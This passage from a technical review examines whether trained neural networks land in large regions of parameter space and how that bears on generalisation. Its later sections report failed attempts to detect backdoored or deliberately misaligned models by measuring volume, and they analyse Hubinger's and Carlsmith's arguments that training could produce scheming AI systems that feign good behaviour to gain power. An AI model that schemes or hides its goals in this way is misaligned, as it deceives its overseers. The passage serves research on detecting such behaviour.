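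The solution comes from Wang and Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, which physicists have used since 2001. Instead of drawing each network afresh, it takes a random walk through the space of weights and favours combinations of *A* and *Q* that are rare. At the start, the estimate of *g* is 1 for every combination, and a number *f* is set to about 2.718. For networks with binary weights, the method then works as follows:

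1. Propose a move by flipping a few randomly chosen weights.
2. Calculate the training and test accuracy of the new network.
3. Accept the move with probability min(1, *g*<sub>old</sub>/*g*<sub>new</sub>), where *g*<sub>old</sub> and *g*<sub>new</sub> are the current estimates for the old and new combinations of accuracies. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate of *g* for the walk's current combination by *f*, and record the visit.
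5. Once every combination has had at least about 80 per cent of the average number of visits, erase the record of visits, replace *f* with its square root and continue. Stop when *f* is extremely close to 1.

If the estimates were exactly right, the walk would visit every combination equally often. Proposals lead to common combinations more often, but step 3 rejects more of those moves, and the two effects cancel. If the estimate for some combination is too low, the walk visits it too often, and each visit raises the estimate. The large early values of *f* quickly produce rough estimates, and the smaller later values refine them.

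An invented example shows how much faster this is than guessing. Suppose there are eleven levels of training accuracy, each with a tenth as many networks as the level below. Guessing finds a network at the top level about once in 11 billion draws. Now suppose flipping a few weights leads one level up with probability 0.05 and one level down with probability 0.5. If the estimates of *g* are right, step 3 accepts every upward move and a tenth of the downward ones, so the walk goes up and down equally often. Starting from the bottom, it reaches the top after about 1,100 proposals on average. The walk is faster because flipping a few weights in a network that gets 299 of 300 images right is much more likely to produce one that gets all 300 right than drawing a new network at random.

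Wang and Landau tested the method on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Exact counts are available for a 32 × 32 grid, which has 2<sup>1024</sup> arrangements, and the method's average error in the logarithm of *g* was 0.035 per cent. The logarithm peaks at about 700, where an error of that size puts *g* itself within about 30 per cent of the exact count. No exact counts exist for networks of a useful size, so the evidence that the method works on them is less direct.

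The walk uses the test labels to determine each step. This would be cheating if the walk were a training method, but its purpose is to measure how many networks have each test accuracy.

### Networks that beat their trained counterparts

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the method to a toy problem in which black and red dots form the two arms of a spiral. The network gets a dot's position and must predict its colour. There were 40 training dots, and the networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units, which gives them between 116 and 258 weights. Zhang measured volume at each level of training loss *L*, and calculated the average test accuracy of all the networks at that level:

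$$\langle Q \rangle_L = \frac{\int Q\, g(L,Q)\, dQ}{\int g(L,Q)\, dQ} .$$

Zhang also trained 100 networks for each of eight combinations of depth, width and training time, using Adam on all 40 dots at once. The average test accuracy for each combination was between 71 and 78 per cent. Random networks with the same training loss averaged between 83 and 87 per cent, and beat the trained ones by 9 to 12 percentage points in every case. Peleg and Hein later found the opposite with LeNets, where trained networks beat random ones.

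*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) extended this to larger networks and real data. For all but the smallest networks, it replaced the random flips with molecular dynamics, a way of simulating moving atoms. Each weight acts as the position of an atom, and the running estimate of the entropy supplies a force that pushes the network away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited. This is much faster because it moves all the weights at once. The table compares networks with the highest entropy at a given training loss with networks that reached the same loss through SGD.

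| Task | Training examples | Weights | High-entropy networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, two classes | 40 | 116 (smallest) | Much better in all eight experiments |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| MNIST digits, ten classes | 250 | 362 | Better |
| CIFAR-10, deer or frog | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
| Electronic property of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

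On MNIST, at a training loss of about 0.04, high-entropy networks classified about 76 per cent of test images correctly and SGD networks 68 per cent. Yang and colleagues checked the 76 per cent figure with an ordinary molecular simulation, which lets the network settle at a low temperature without estimating entropy. Its test accuracy rose slowly towards 76 per cent. Falling training loss could have explained the rise, so they looked only at moments when the loss was between 0.04 and 0.041. Accuracy still increased with time, as expected if the simulation was drifting towards larger volumes with better generalisation. This is good evidence that the 76 per cent is not an artefact of the Wang-Landau calculation.

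The advantage shrank as networks got wider. In a version of the spiral task where the network predicts a number instead of a colour, Yang and colleagues used 250 training points and two hidden layers with 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 units each. The advantage was gone at 1,000 units, where the network had 1,005,001 weights. They used Adam for this comparison because SGD did much worse. On house prices, the advantage almost disappeared at a width of 100 units.

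Yang and colleagues conclude that networks which generalise well occupy more of parameter space than those which do not, and that this explains why training finds them. Their data support the first claim. But if training sampled networks in proportion to volume at each level of loss, trained networks would have been as accurate as the high-entropy ones, and in most of the experiments they were less accurate. The results for narrow networks are therefore evidence against proportional sampling, though they support the idea that good solutions are common. At the largest widths, trained and high-entropy networks perform equally well on average, which is compatible with proportional sampling.

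The clearest advantages also come from unusually small networks. The MNIST network had only 362 weights for 250 images, whereas the networks whose generalisation is puzzling have many times more weights than examples. Gradient descent may have more trouble finding good solutions in such small networks.

### Equal loss and equal accuracy

As in the LeNet experiments, fixing the training loss is a different test from fixing training accuracy at 100 per cent. Zhang limited every weight to a fixed range, so a network could not reach a very low loss just by scaling up its weights, and had to separate the two colours by a comfortable margin. If networks with larger margins generalise better, the average network at a very low loss will do better than the average network that fits the training set. The high-entropy results therefore show that typical networks do well at the low loss that training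 reaches, whereas guess and check accepts any network that fits, however high its loss.

The range of weights the experimenter allows also matters. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured the entropy of a small transformer that learns to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 67. Training on this task often produces grokking, where a network first memorises the training examples and generalises only much later. When each weight was confined to a fixed range, typical networks did far better than trained ones at the same loss. Fixing the overall size of the weights at a value known to prevent grokking removed most of this advantage. Much of the advantage had arisen because training spent a long time among poor solutions, which a simple change to the training procedure avoided.

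### From 30 to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues proposed that Peleg and Hein reached the opposite result from Yang and colleagues because the two groups used different amounts of data. The guess-and-check experiments had mostly used up to 32 images, and Pakman and colleagues place the high-entropy experiments in the "high sample regime". That description doesn't fit very well, since the spiral task had 40 training points and the MNIST task 250 images. The smallest networks did have unusually many examples per weight, but the high-entropy experiments also differed from guess and check in width and in what they held fixed, so data size alone cannot explain the opposite results.

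Their experiment is still the best available test of what happens as the training set grows, because it changes the amount of data and keeps the rest the same. It used networks whose weights are all −1 or 1 and three architectures:

- The base model has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights.
- The deeper model adds a second convolutional layer, for a total of 76,282 weights.
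- The wider model has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

Each had to sort MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images into ten classes, given 30, 300 or 600 training images split equally among the classes. The test set had 10,000 images.

To save time, the researchers counted only networks with at most five training errors, and only within a range of test accuracy about ten percentage points wide around the peak. They divided this range into overlapping sections and ran a separate walk in each, on its own graphics processor. Walks in overlapping sections could periodically swap networks. With 300 or 600 training images, the calculations took between 274 and 645 hours (almost 27 days). The longest was for the wider model on 600 MNIST images, and each of its walks made about 970 million proposals.

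Guessing would have been infeasible, because going from 300 images to 600 would take between about 10<sup>37</sup> and 10<sup>53</sup> times as many guesses, based on the accuracies of random fitting networks in the next table.

The table gives the results for the base model on MNIST. Full-batch gradient descent uses every training image at each step, and SGD uses batches of 5, 30 or 60 images, depending on the size of the training set. Both use Adam.

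| Training images | Typical random fitting network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

### Does the gap close?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training "generally diminishes" as the training set grows. This is right if the advantage is measured in percentage points. For the base model on MNIST, full-batch gradient descent's lead over typical random networks fell from 30.2 points to 13.5, and SGD's lead fell from 27.4 to 6.7. The lead was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for every combination of data set, architecture and training method.

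But the lead never disappeared. Trained networks were better on average in all 36 comparisons, by at least 5.4 points. Most of the decline happened between 30 and 300 images, and in four of the twelve series the lead grew again between 300 and 600. For the deeper model on MNIST, full-batch gradient descent went from 8.3 points ahead to 12.6.

A lead in percentage points can also shrink because both methods are approaching perfect accuracy, so it is useful to compare error rates too. With 30 MNIST images, the base model's typical random network made 1.73 times as many errors as one trained with full-batch gradient descent. With 600 images it made 2.17 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of full-batch training grew. The advantage of SGD shrank, with the ratio falling from 1.62 to 1.37. The next table gives these ratios for all the models, calculated from the published accuracies.

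| Data and model | Errors relative to full-batch, 30 images | Errors relative to full-batch, 600 images | Errors relative to SGD, 30 images | Errors relative to SGD, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 1.73 | 2.17 | 1.62 | 1.37 |
| MNIST, deeper | 1.57 | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| MNIST, wider | 1.71 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 1.66 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
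| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.58 |

On Fashion-MNIST, random networks caught up by this measure too, though with the wider model they barely gained on SGD. On MNIST, they fell further behind full-batch gradient descent with all three architectures, and behind SGD with two of the three. Some of these changes are small, and the SGD results varied a lot between runs. For example, with the base model and 300 MNIST images, SGD's accuracy was 78.3 ± 8.0 per cent.

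A third measure of training's advantage is how much more data random networks would need to match it. In all six combinations of data set and architecture, typical random networks that fitted 600 images, the largest number in the experiment, did worse than networks trained on 300 by either method. Using trained networks instead of random ones therefore helped more than doubling the data.

Typical fitting networks improve greatly with more data, from 28.5 to 75.0 per cent in the main example. No optimiser is involved, so the architecture and the data account for all of that improvement. The data do not establish that the gap with trained networks is closing, and predicting that typical fitting networks would eventually match trained ones is an extrapolation. The original puzzle concerns training sets about a hundred times larger than the largest one here.

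The choice of training method matters as much as the choice between training and random sampling. With 600 MNIST images, full-batch gradient descent beat SGD by 6.8 points on the base model, and SGD beat random networks by 6.7. Full-batch gradient descent had a higher average than SGD in 16 of the 18 settings, so the noise from small batches can't explain trained networks' advantage. It also means that when the gap between SGD and random networks narrows, this may be partly because SGD does badly.

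The studies also disagree about the effects of architecture. Random networks in the wider binary model did slightly better than those in the base model in five of six cases. Width made little difference to guessed networks in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and it made typical fitting networks worse in Zhang's spiral experiments. Depth helped in the spiral experiments, hurt the guessed LeNets and had mixed effects in the binary networks. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and data. That seems right, and it is also a reason not to generalise from their three architectures.

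### Binary weights and a substitute for gradient descent

Restricting weights to −1 and 1 makes volume simply the number of networks, because every setting counts equally. It also prevents a network from becoming more confident by scaling up a layer, the complication that spoiled the early comparison of guessing with SGD.

However, gradient descent cannot train such a network directly, because it makes small changes to the weights and a binary weight can only flip. Pakman and colleagues therefore used a method called BinaryConnect, which stores a continuous number for each weight and uses only the number's sign to calculate the network's output. The gradient then adjusts the continuous number, and the binary weight flips if that number changes sign.

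BinaryConnect is a workaround and may not have the same inductive bias as ordinary SGD. It may also find worse solutions than another method would. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for their trained networks, whereas Pakman and colleagues report a single learning rate for all their experiments. If better tuning would have helped, the advantage of training is larger than the table suggests. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training.

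The count of random networks is also uncertain, because a walk allowed at most five training errors could get stuck if the fitting networks form separate groups with only worse networks between them. Swapping networks between walks may not help, because all the walks have the same error limit. Pakman and colleagues show four independent runs for one case, the deeper model with 30 MNIST images. Repeated runs with 600 images, where walks seem most likely to get stuck, would be more informative, but each would take weeks.

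### Average accuracy and individual functions

The density of states bears directly on claim (b), that typical fitting networks generalise about as well as trained ones, but much less on claim (a), that SGD finds each function in proportion to its posterior probability. This is because *g*(*A*, *Q*) adds together all networks with the same two accuracies, regardless of which images they get wrong. On a ten-class test set of 10,000 images, for example, there are about 10<sup>4,800</sup> ways to get exactly 75 per cent right.

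A difference in accuracy, however, is enough to rule out an exact match in the functions' probabilities, and it can rule out a looser match too. Full-batch gradient descent on 600 MNIST images gave the base model an accuracy of 88.5 ± 0.5 per cent, so nearly every run must have scored above 85 per cent. If gradient descent found each function with a probability within a factor of ten of its posterior probability, at least about a tenth of random fitting networks would also score above 85 per cent. Hardly any do, because their distribution has a narrow peak at 75 per cent and falls off rapidly on both sides. The two sets of probabilities for these binary networks therefore don't agree even to within a factor of ten.

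This does not contradict the close match that Mingard and colleagues found on MNIST with two classes, 10,000 training images, continuous weights and functions defined on only 100 test images. It shows that their result does not carry over to every network and training method.

More data could make trained networks rarer among random ones even as the gap in accuracy narrows. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak in random networks' accuracy became sharper as the training set grew, for every architecture and both data sets. They relate this to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025), which examines how the volume of low-loss regions depends on the amount of data. As an invented example, suppose that random networks' accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points and that trained networks are 30 points above the peak, or 6 standard deviations. If more data reduces the standard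 deviation to 1 point and the lead to 13, trained networks are 13 standard deviations above the peak and much rarer among random networks. We don't know whether this happens in practice, because the published curves stop too close to the peak. For the base model with 300 MNIST images, they cover accuracies from 62.0 to 71.9 per cent, while the trained networks averaged 78.3 and 83.2 per cent.

Two networks that compute the same function can still respond differently to further training. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two transformers on addition with remainders, one trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and one sampled from the high-entropy region. Both answered every possible question correctly, so they computed the same function. The researchers then trained each network further on the original examples plus 500 new ones with random labels. Accuracy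 on the original test questions fell to about 75 per cent for the AdamW network, but only to about 95 per cent for the high-entropy one. The comparison used only one starting network of each kind, and their training losses differed somewhat, so it is unclear how general the effect is. But the two networks had very different weights. One matrix in the attention layer made substantial use of about 97 of its 128 directions in the high-entropy network, and of only about two in the AdamW network.

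## Measuring the volume around one trained network

Counting the networks that fit the training data took weeks even for small image classifiers, and language models are far too large for it. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the local volume of a single trained network, which is the prior probability of the region around it where behaviour stays nearly the same. This only requires running the network many times with altered weights.

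### How the estimator works

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used an early form of the method, which Scherlis and Belrose refined in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. The basic version has four steps:

1. Pick a random direction in parameter space, which means a particular combination of changes to all the weights.
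2. Move away from the trained weights in that direction until behaviour has changed by a set amount, and record the distance *r*.
3. Repeat for many random directions.
4. Average *r*<sup>n</sup>, where *n* is the number of weights, and multiply by ω<sub>n</sub>, the volume of an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1:

$$V = \omega_n\, \mathbb{E}[r^n].$$

With two weights, this is the average of π*r*<sup>2</sup>. It gives the right area if you can reach every point in the shape from the starting point along a straight line that stays inside the shape. Otherwise, it leaves out the points you can't reach this way, even if the network behaves identically there.

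Huang and colleagues stopped moving when the training loss reached 0.1. Scherlis and Belrose mostly used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered network's predicted probabilities are from the original's. They stopped when it averaged 0.01 nats over a set of held-out inputs. If the original network gives two answers equal probability, changing the odds to 57:43 gives about this divergence.

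In some directions, the weights can change by any amount without reaching the limit. For example, a few pixels are always blank in the handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value. This makes the region's ordinary volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by the bell curve used to draw the starting weights, which makes the result a probability.

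### Why the estimate is usually too small

With enough random directions, the average would converge on the true volume, but for a large network no practical number is enough. Suppose a network has 4,810 weights and its region is an ellipsoid, with half the axes having a radius of 1 and half a radius of 100. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction mixes all the axes, so it reaches the edge early because of the short ones. Nearly every direction gives a distance of about 1.41, which makes the estimate too small by a factor of about 10<sup>4,086</sup>. Most of the volume lies in directions made up almost entirely of the long axes, where *r* is about 70, and random sampling almost never draws one of these.

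Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimate is never negative and its average equals the true volume, so the chance that it is at least 10<sup>m</sup> times too large is at most one in 10<sup>m</sup>. When estimates from two versions of the method differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, the larger one is almost certainly more accurate.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. In the example, they could divide distances along the long axes by 10 and multiply those along the short axes by 10. The two changes cancel out, so the volume stays the same. The region becomes a ball of radius 10, so measuring along any direction gives the correct volume.

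For a real network, Scherlis and Belrose have to guess which directions are flat. The Adam optimiser keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and weights with small gradients can usually move further. Using these averages gave much larger volume estimates on all three networks they tested. The full matrix of curvatures would be ideal for an ellipsoid, but surprisingly it hardly helped on the one network small enough to try it. They say it is still unclear how close their best estimates are to the truth. One reason for caution is that the longest direction sampled dominates the average. With 4,810 weights, a direction 1 per cent longer than another contributes about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> times as much.

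### From a probability to a description length

The three networks were a 4,810-weight classifier of handwritten digits, a 3.4-million-weight image classifier called ConvNeXt, trained on CIFAR-10, and Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose estimated that the chance of drawing random weights inside the region is about

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^8}},$$

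or one in a number with 360 million zeros. Dividing 3.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> by log<sub>10</sub> 2 gives about 1.2 billion bits.

This is a description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in an agreed code. If a sender and receiver both know the distribution of starting weights, they can give a region with probability 2<sup>-k</sup> a codeword of about *k* bits. Under this code, it would take about 150 megabytes to specify a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M.

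The 1.2 billion bits come to about 39 bits per weight. An ordinary file stores each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so simply copying the weights would give a shorter description of the network. This may be partly because the method underestimates volume, which makes 1.2 billion bits an upper limit for this code, and perhaps a very loose one. The code is also inefficient for any weights that grew much larger during training, because the bell curve makes them extremely improbable.

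The minimum description length principle links local volume to generalisation. It favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. If two networks fit the training data equally well, the one in the larger region has the shorter combined description. Scherlis and Belrose therefore predicted that networks that generalise well would have larger regions than those that fit the training data but generalise badly. They also predicted that local volume would usually fall during training, as a network learns more.

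### The local learning coefficient

Local volume is closely related to the local learning coefficient, the exponent λ in the power law *V*(*c*) ∼ *c*<sup>λ</sup> for the volume in which the loss stays within *c* of its minimum. The coefficient describes how fast the volume shrinks as *c* decreases, but not how large the volume is. For example, suppose one region has a volume of 10<sup>-50</sup>*c*<sup>10</sup> and another has a volume of *c*<sup>12</sup>. The first has the smaller λ, so it becomes the larger region as *c* shrinks, but only once *c* is below 10<sup>-25</sup>. At *c* = 0.01, the second is larger by a factor of 10<sup>46</sup>. Scherlis and Belrose want to compare regions at practical values of *c*, so they measure the volume itself.

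When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit *c* for Pythia, the volume grew roughly as *c*<sup>n/2</sup>, as it would if behaviour changed quadratically in every direction. Published estimates of λ for neural networks are lower than *n*/2, because the loss is flat in many directions. Scherlis and Belrose think the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of training loss, or from the bell curve, which restricts how much flat directions contribute.

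Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected λ to description length. Their code gives a region a codeword of length

$$\log \frac{\text{total volume}}{V(\epsilon)},$$

where ε is the error the sender will tolerate. With *m* training examples, the best tolerance is about 1/*m*, and the cost beyond the ideal code for the data is then about λ log *m*. They also compressed language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion weights, until the loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less compression. For quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training.

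Testing whether a network still works after its weights are rounded is a useful check on estimates of λ for large models, but it is weaker evidence that large regions contain simple functions. Rounding every weight moves the network only a small distance in parameter space, so a network in a large region should tolerate it almost by definition. Calling a function simple because its region is large comes close to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity.

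### Networks trained to fail

To test whether bad solutions occupy less space, Huang and colleagues needed networks that fit the training data and generalise badly, which ordinary training rarely produces. They made them by "poisoning" the loss:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{train}} + \beta\,L_{\text{poison}} .$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the training set, and the second rewards wrong answers on a separate poison set. A higher β puts more weight on the second term.

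Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers. The ordinary network classified 97.1 per cent of test images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2 per cent, though both were perfect on the training set. Using 3,000 random directions per network, they found that the regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of one they used on CIFAR-10, a radius about 9 per cent larger in every direction would produce that difference.

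They explain the link with margins. Changing the weights slightly shifts the boundary between classes, and if the boundary runs close to the training points, some of them fall on the wrong side. They tested this on a problem where the right boundary is a circle between two rings of points. When the gap between the rings was wide, training found the circle. When it was narrow, the networks instead learned irregular boundaries that picked out points of one class and avoided most of the other. A preference for large regions can therefore lead training away from the right boundary.

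Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning test with ConvNeXt. The poisoned network ended with a smaller local volume than the ordinary network, even when they measured it on clean training images, where the two behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network's volume was larger. It fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on the validation and poison sets diverged sharply. They think poisoning first slowed learning and later caused overfitting. Pythia's local volume fell steeply early in training and then declined smoothly.

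These results may not be good evidence about generalisation. A poisoned network has to fit the training set and also get a particular set of other images wrong, so it has to store more information. That alone could make its region smaller. A fairer test would also give some networks extra examples with correct labels.

### More data, smaller regions

Fan, Sandlund and Ko ran this test in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on different amounts of MNIST, from 60 images to the full 60,000. They then measured the volume of the region around each network using the training loss on different subsets of the data. Each set of training images determines a loss landscape (the loss at every setting of the weights), so the region around one network can be large in one landscape and small in another.

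All the networks fitted the same 60 images, but the one trained on nothing else had the largest region in the loss landscape for those images and did worst on new ones. Networks trained on 60 images averaged 67.5 per cent accuracy on the test set, compared with 97.7 per cent for those trained on all 60,000. The volumes below are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Network trained on | Volume in 60-image landscape | Volume in 600-image landscape | Volume in 6,000-image landscape |
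|---|---|---|---|
| 60 images | 10<sup>900</sup> | 0 | 0 |
| 600 images | 10<sup>700</sup> | 10<sup>600</sup> | 0 |
| 6,000 images | 10<sup>500</sup> | 10<sup>450</sup> | 10<sup>400</sup> |

Each network has the largest region in the loss landscape of the data it was trained on. When images are added to the training set, networks that misclassify too many of them exceed the loss limit, and their regions disappear. The region around the best network also shrinks, but it becomes the largest one left. Fan and colleagues found this pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and the house-number dataset.

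The results count against the idea that flatter solutions, whose weights can change a lot without raising the loss much, generalise better. In the 60-image landscape, the flattest of the networks is the least accurate. The results are still consistent with the idea that training favours large volumes, because the network that training finds on 60 images has the largest region. The volume hypothesis then explains why small data sets give poor results, since solutions that generalise well exist but occupy too little of parameter space for training to find them.

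Flatter minima still seem to generalise better when the training data stay the same. Training with smaller batches led to larger regions and better generalisation, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Adding incorrectly labelled examples shrank the regions more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, so the extra information does not fully explain the poisoning results.

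On MNIST, the largest distance *r* fell roughly as the number of training images to the power −0.18, so a thousand times as much data reduced it to about 28 per cent of its original value. In a network the size of the one tested, with about 235,000 weights, that lowers the estimated volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent depends heavily on the loss limit. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the exponent to −0.26.

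The pattern failed on two other tasks, modular addition and a toy problem with points arranged in a spiral, when the training sets were large. There, networks trained on more data sometimes had larger regions than the network trained on the data set in question. Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions can have a large combined volume, and that the differences were about as large as those between random starts. Both points are reasonable, but if the hypothesis is about combined volume, the agreement on MNIST is also weaker support for it, because nobody counted the regions there either.

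### Which volume hypothesis?

Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis. Of the three versions they distinguish, the strong one is that training samples weights from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks, because SGD samples weights in the wrong proportions within a single basin, as in the earlier quadratic example, and reaching the posterior with Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long.

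They prefer a version that applies only between basins, in which the chance of training ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the basin that contains it. This version can hold even if SGD favours some parts of a basin over others.

They also endorse a weaker version. Take two regions *A* and *B*, both with low training loss, and let μ be the prior probability of each. Let *d* be the chance that training ends in a region divided by the chance that random weights land there. Then

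$$\frac{P(\text{training ends in } A)}{P(\text{training ends in } B)} = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)} \times \frac{d(A)}{d(B)} .$$

The hypothesis is that, on a logarithmic scale, differences in volume matter more than SGD's preferences relative to volume. For example, if *A* had 10<sup>10,000</sup> times the volume of *B*, and SGD favoured *B* by a factor of 10<sup>3,000</sup> relative to its volume, training would still end in *A* far more often. This version can therefore be true even if SGD is very far from proportional sampling, so evidence for it gives little support to claim (a), that SGD matches the posterior function by function.

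It also differs from claim (b), that a typical network that fits the training data generalises about as well as a trained one. Pakman and colleagues note that two papers, one by Scherlis and Belrose and one by Fan and colleagues, define the hypothesis by the volume of regions with low training error, not by how much of that volume also has low error on new data.

### One region is not the whole function

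Local volume covers only one region of the weights that compute a function, so it leaves out part of the function's prior probability. Some of the missing volume is easy to account for. The units in a hidden layer of 1,000 can be ordered in about 4 × 10<sup>2,567</sup> ways, each giving an equivalent network, but including them all would barely change an estimate of one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. Nobody knows how many other regions compute the function with weights that differ by more than reordering or a similar symmetry.

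Comparing the local volumes around two networks can therefore give the wrong answer about which function takes up more parameter space. On modular addition, Fan and colleagues found that the region around a network shrank steadily as it went from memorising to generalising. But in the entropy measurements on a similar task, which count all the networks at a given loss, typical networks generalised well. These results don't directly contradict each other because the networks differed, but both could be true of the same network if good solutions form many small regions.

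A single number may not adequately describe the volume around even one trained network. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (Bae and Jeong, 2026) estimated how much low-loss volume lies at each distance from trained networks with about 2,500 weights. When the labels of nearby training points were more mixed, volume fell mainly close to the trained weights. Further out, the rate of decline was nearly the same for all the data sets.

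None of these studies measured how often SGD reaches a region. Comparing the volumes of a good network and a poisoned one shows that randomly drawn weights are more likely to land in the good network's region, but not that SGD finds the good network because of its volume. An optimiser with a strong bias of its own could also avoid poisoned solutions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the probability of drawing starting weights that train to a given behaviour, which would be almost exactly the probability that training produces it. Comparing that estimate with local volume would test the hypothesis directly, but they have not done so.

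### Looking for hidden behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume could eventually help detect backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) or scheming, where a model behaves well only because that serves some other aim. In their view, extra hidden reasoning should make a network more complex and its region smaller.

Follow-up work at EleutherAI, the research group where the method was developed, was discouraging. One study measured local volume in random networks with different depths, activation functions and weight sizes. Volume was not smaller in deeper networks or those with larger weights, although these should compute more complex functions. In networks trained on addition with remainders, volume fell during training but did not predict which networks would generalise.

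In 2025, EleutherAI tested the method on language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Adding noise to the models' internal activity had already proved good at identifying them. The method instead adds noise to the weights to measure local volume, and this did poorly at distinguishing the misaligned models from aligned ones. On average, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

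They also tried to identify unusual inputs by calculating a local volume for each one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, treating small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38, and a more elaborate version scored 0.57. The best method based on internal activity scored 0.76. EleutherAI said it had no plans to continue this work, because weights are hard to interpret. It turned to studying how changes in the training data affect a model's behaviour.

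## What the results would license about the goals of trained systems

Researchers have used these experiments in a dispute about what trained AI systems are trying to achieve, although none of the experiments measured this. A system might behave well in training because it has the goals its developers intended. Or it might have other goals and behave well because it expects this to help it pursue them later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls such a system a schemer if it behaves well to gain power for itself or for other AI systems.

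Only a capable system could scheme, because it would have to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current task ends, and judge that doing well now will help it later. Carlsmith put the chance that ordinary training would produce a schemer at about 25 per cent, assuming it produces a system that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that future systems will start scheming of their own accord at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Neither figure comes from a calculation. Much of the disagreement is about which system training will produce when many fit the same data.

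### Hubinger's argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger starts with a network trained on images that each show either one shape in blue or another shape in red. The network can fit these images by sorting on colour or on shape, and only images with the colours swapped reveal which rule it learned. According to Hubinger, networks consistently learn colour. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the cause must be an inductive bias. Hubinger treats whether training produces a loyal system or a schemer as the same kind of problem.

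Hubinger's talk considers two pictures of inductive bias. In the first, training has high path dependence, so the result depends on what the network happens to learn first. The evidence for this includes copies of BERT, an early language model, that sometimes generalised very differently after further training on identical data. In the second, training has low path dependence, so similar runs converge on much the same simple solution whatever happens early on. Hubinger's evidence for this is grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, and simplicity matters mainly in that picture.

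Hubinger then compares three kinds of system that all behave perfectly in training. The first has the developers' goal written into it. The second has a goal such as "do what this person wants" and works out the details. The third has some other long-term goal, such as getting gold coins, and behaves well for strategic reasons. By Hubinger's count, there is essentially one system of the first kind. There are more of the second, because a system can defer to people in many equivalent ways. There are a huge number of the third, because almost any long-term goal gives a system a strategic reason to behave well in training.

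Another version of the argument splits a system into a model of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. All three kinds need about the same world model and planning procedure, so Hubinger compares the shortest goal each could have. A more complicated task makes the developers' goal longer to write down, but a schemer's goal, such as "gold coins, for ever", stays the same length, so the schemer is the simplest of the three if the task is complicated enough.

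The schemer is also slower, because it has to work out that good behaviour serves its real goal. Hubinger doubts that this slowness will prevent scheming, since training methods that favour the least computation seem to generalise badly. In one translation experiment, the networks that were only just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new sentences.

As an argument from volume, this has four premises:

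1. Training ends at each way of fitting the data about as often as its share of parameter space suggests.
2. Simpler functions have larger shares.
3. A schemer is simpler, in that same sense, than a system with the intended goal.
4. Both fit the training data equally well.

The experiments on volume and simplicity are relevant to the first two premises. They provide almost no evidence about whether a schemer would be simpler, and none about whether it would fit the data equally well.

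### From volume to simplicity, and back

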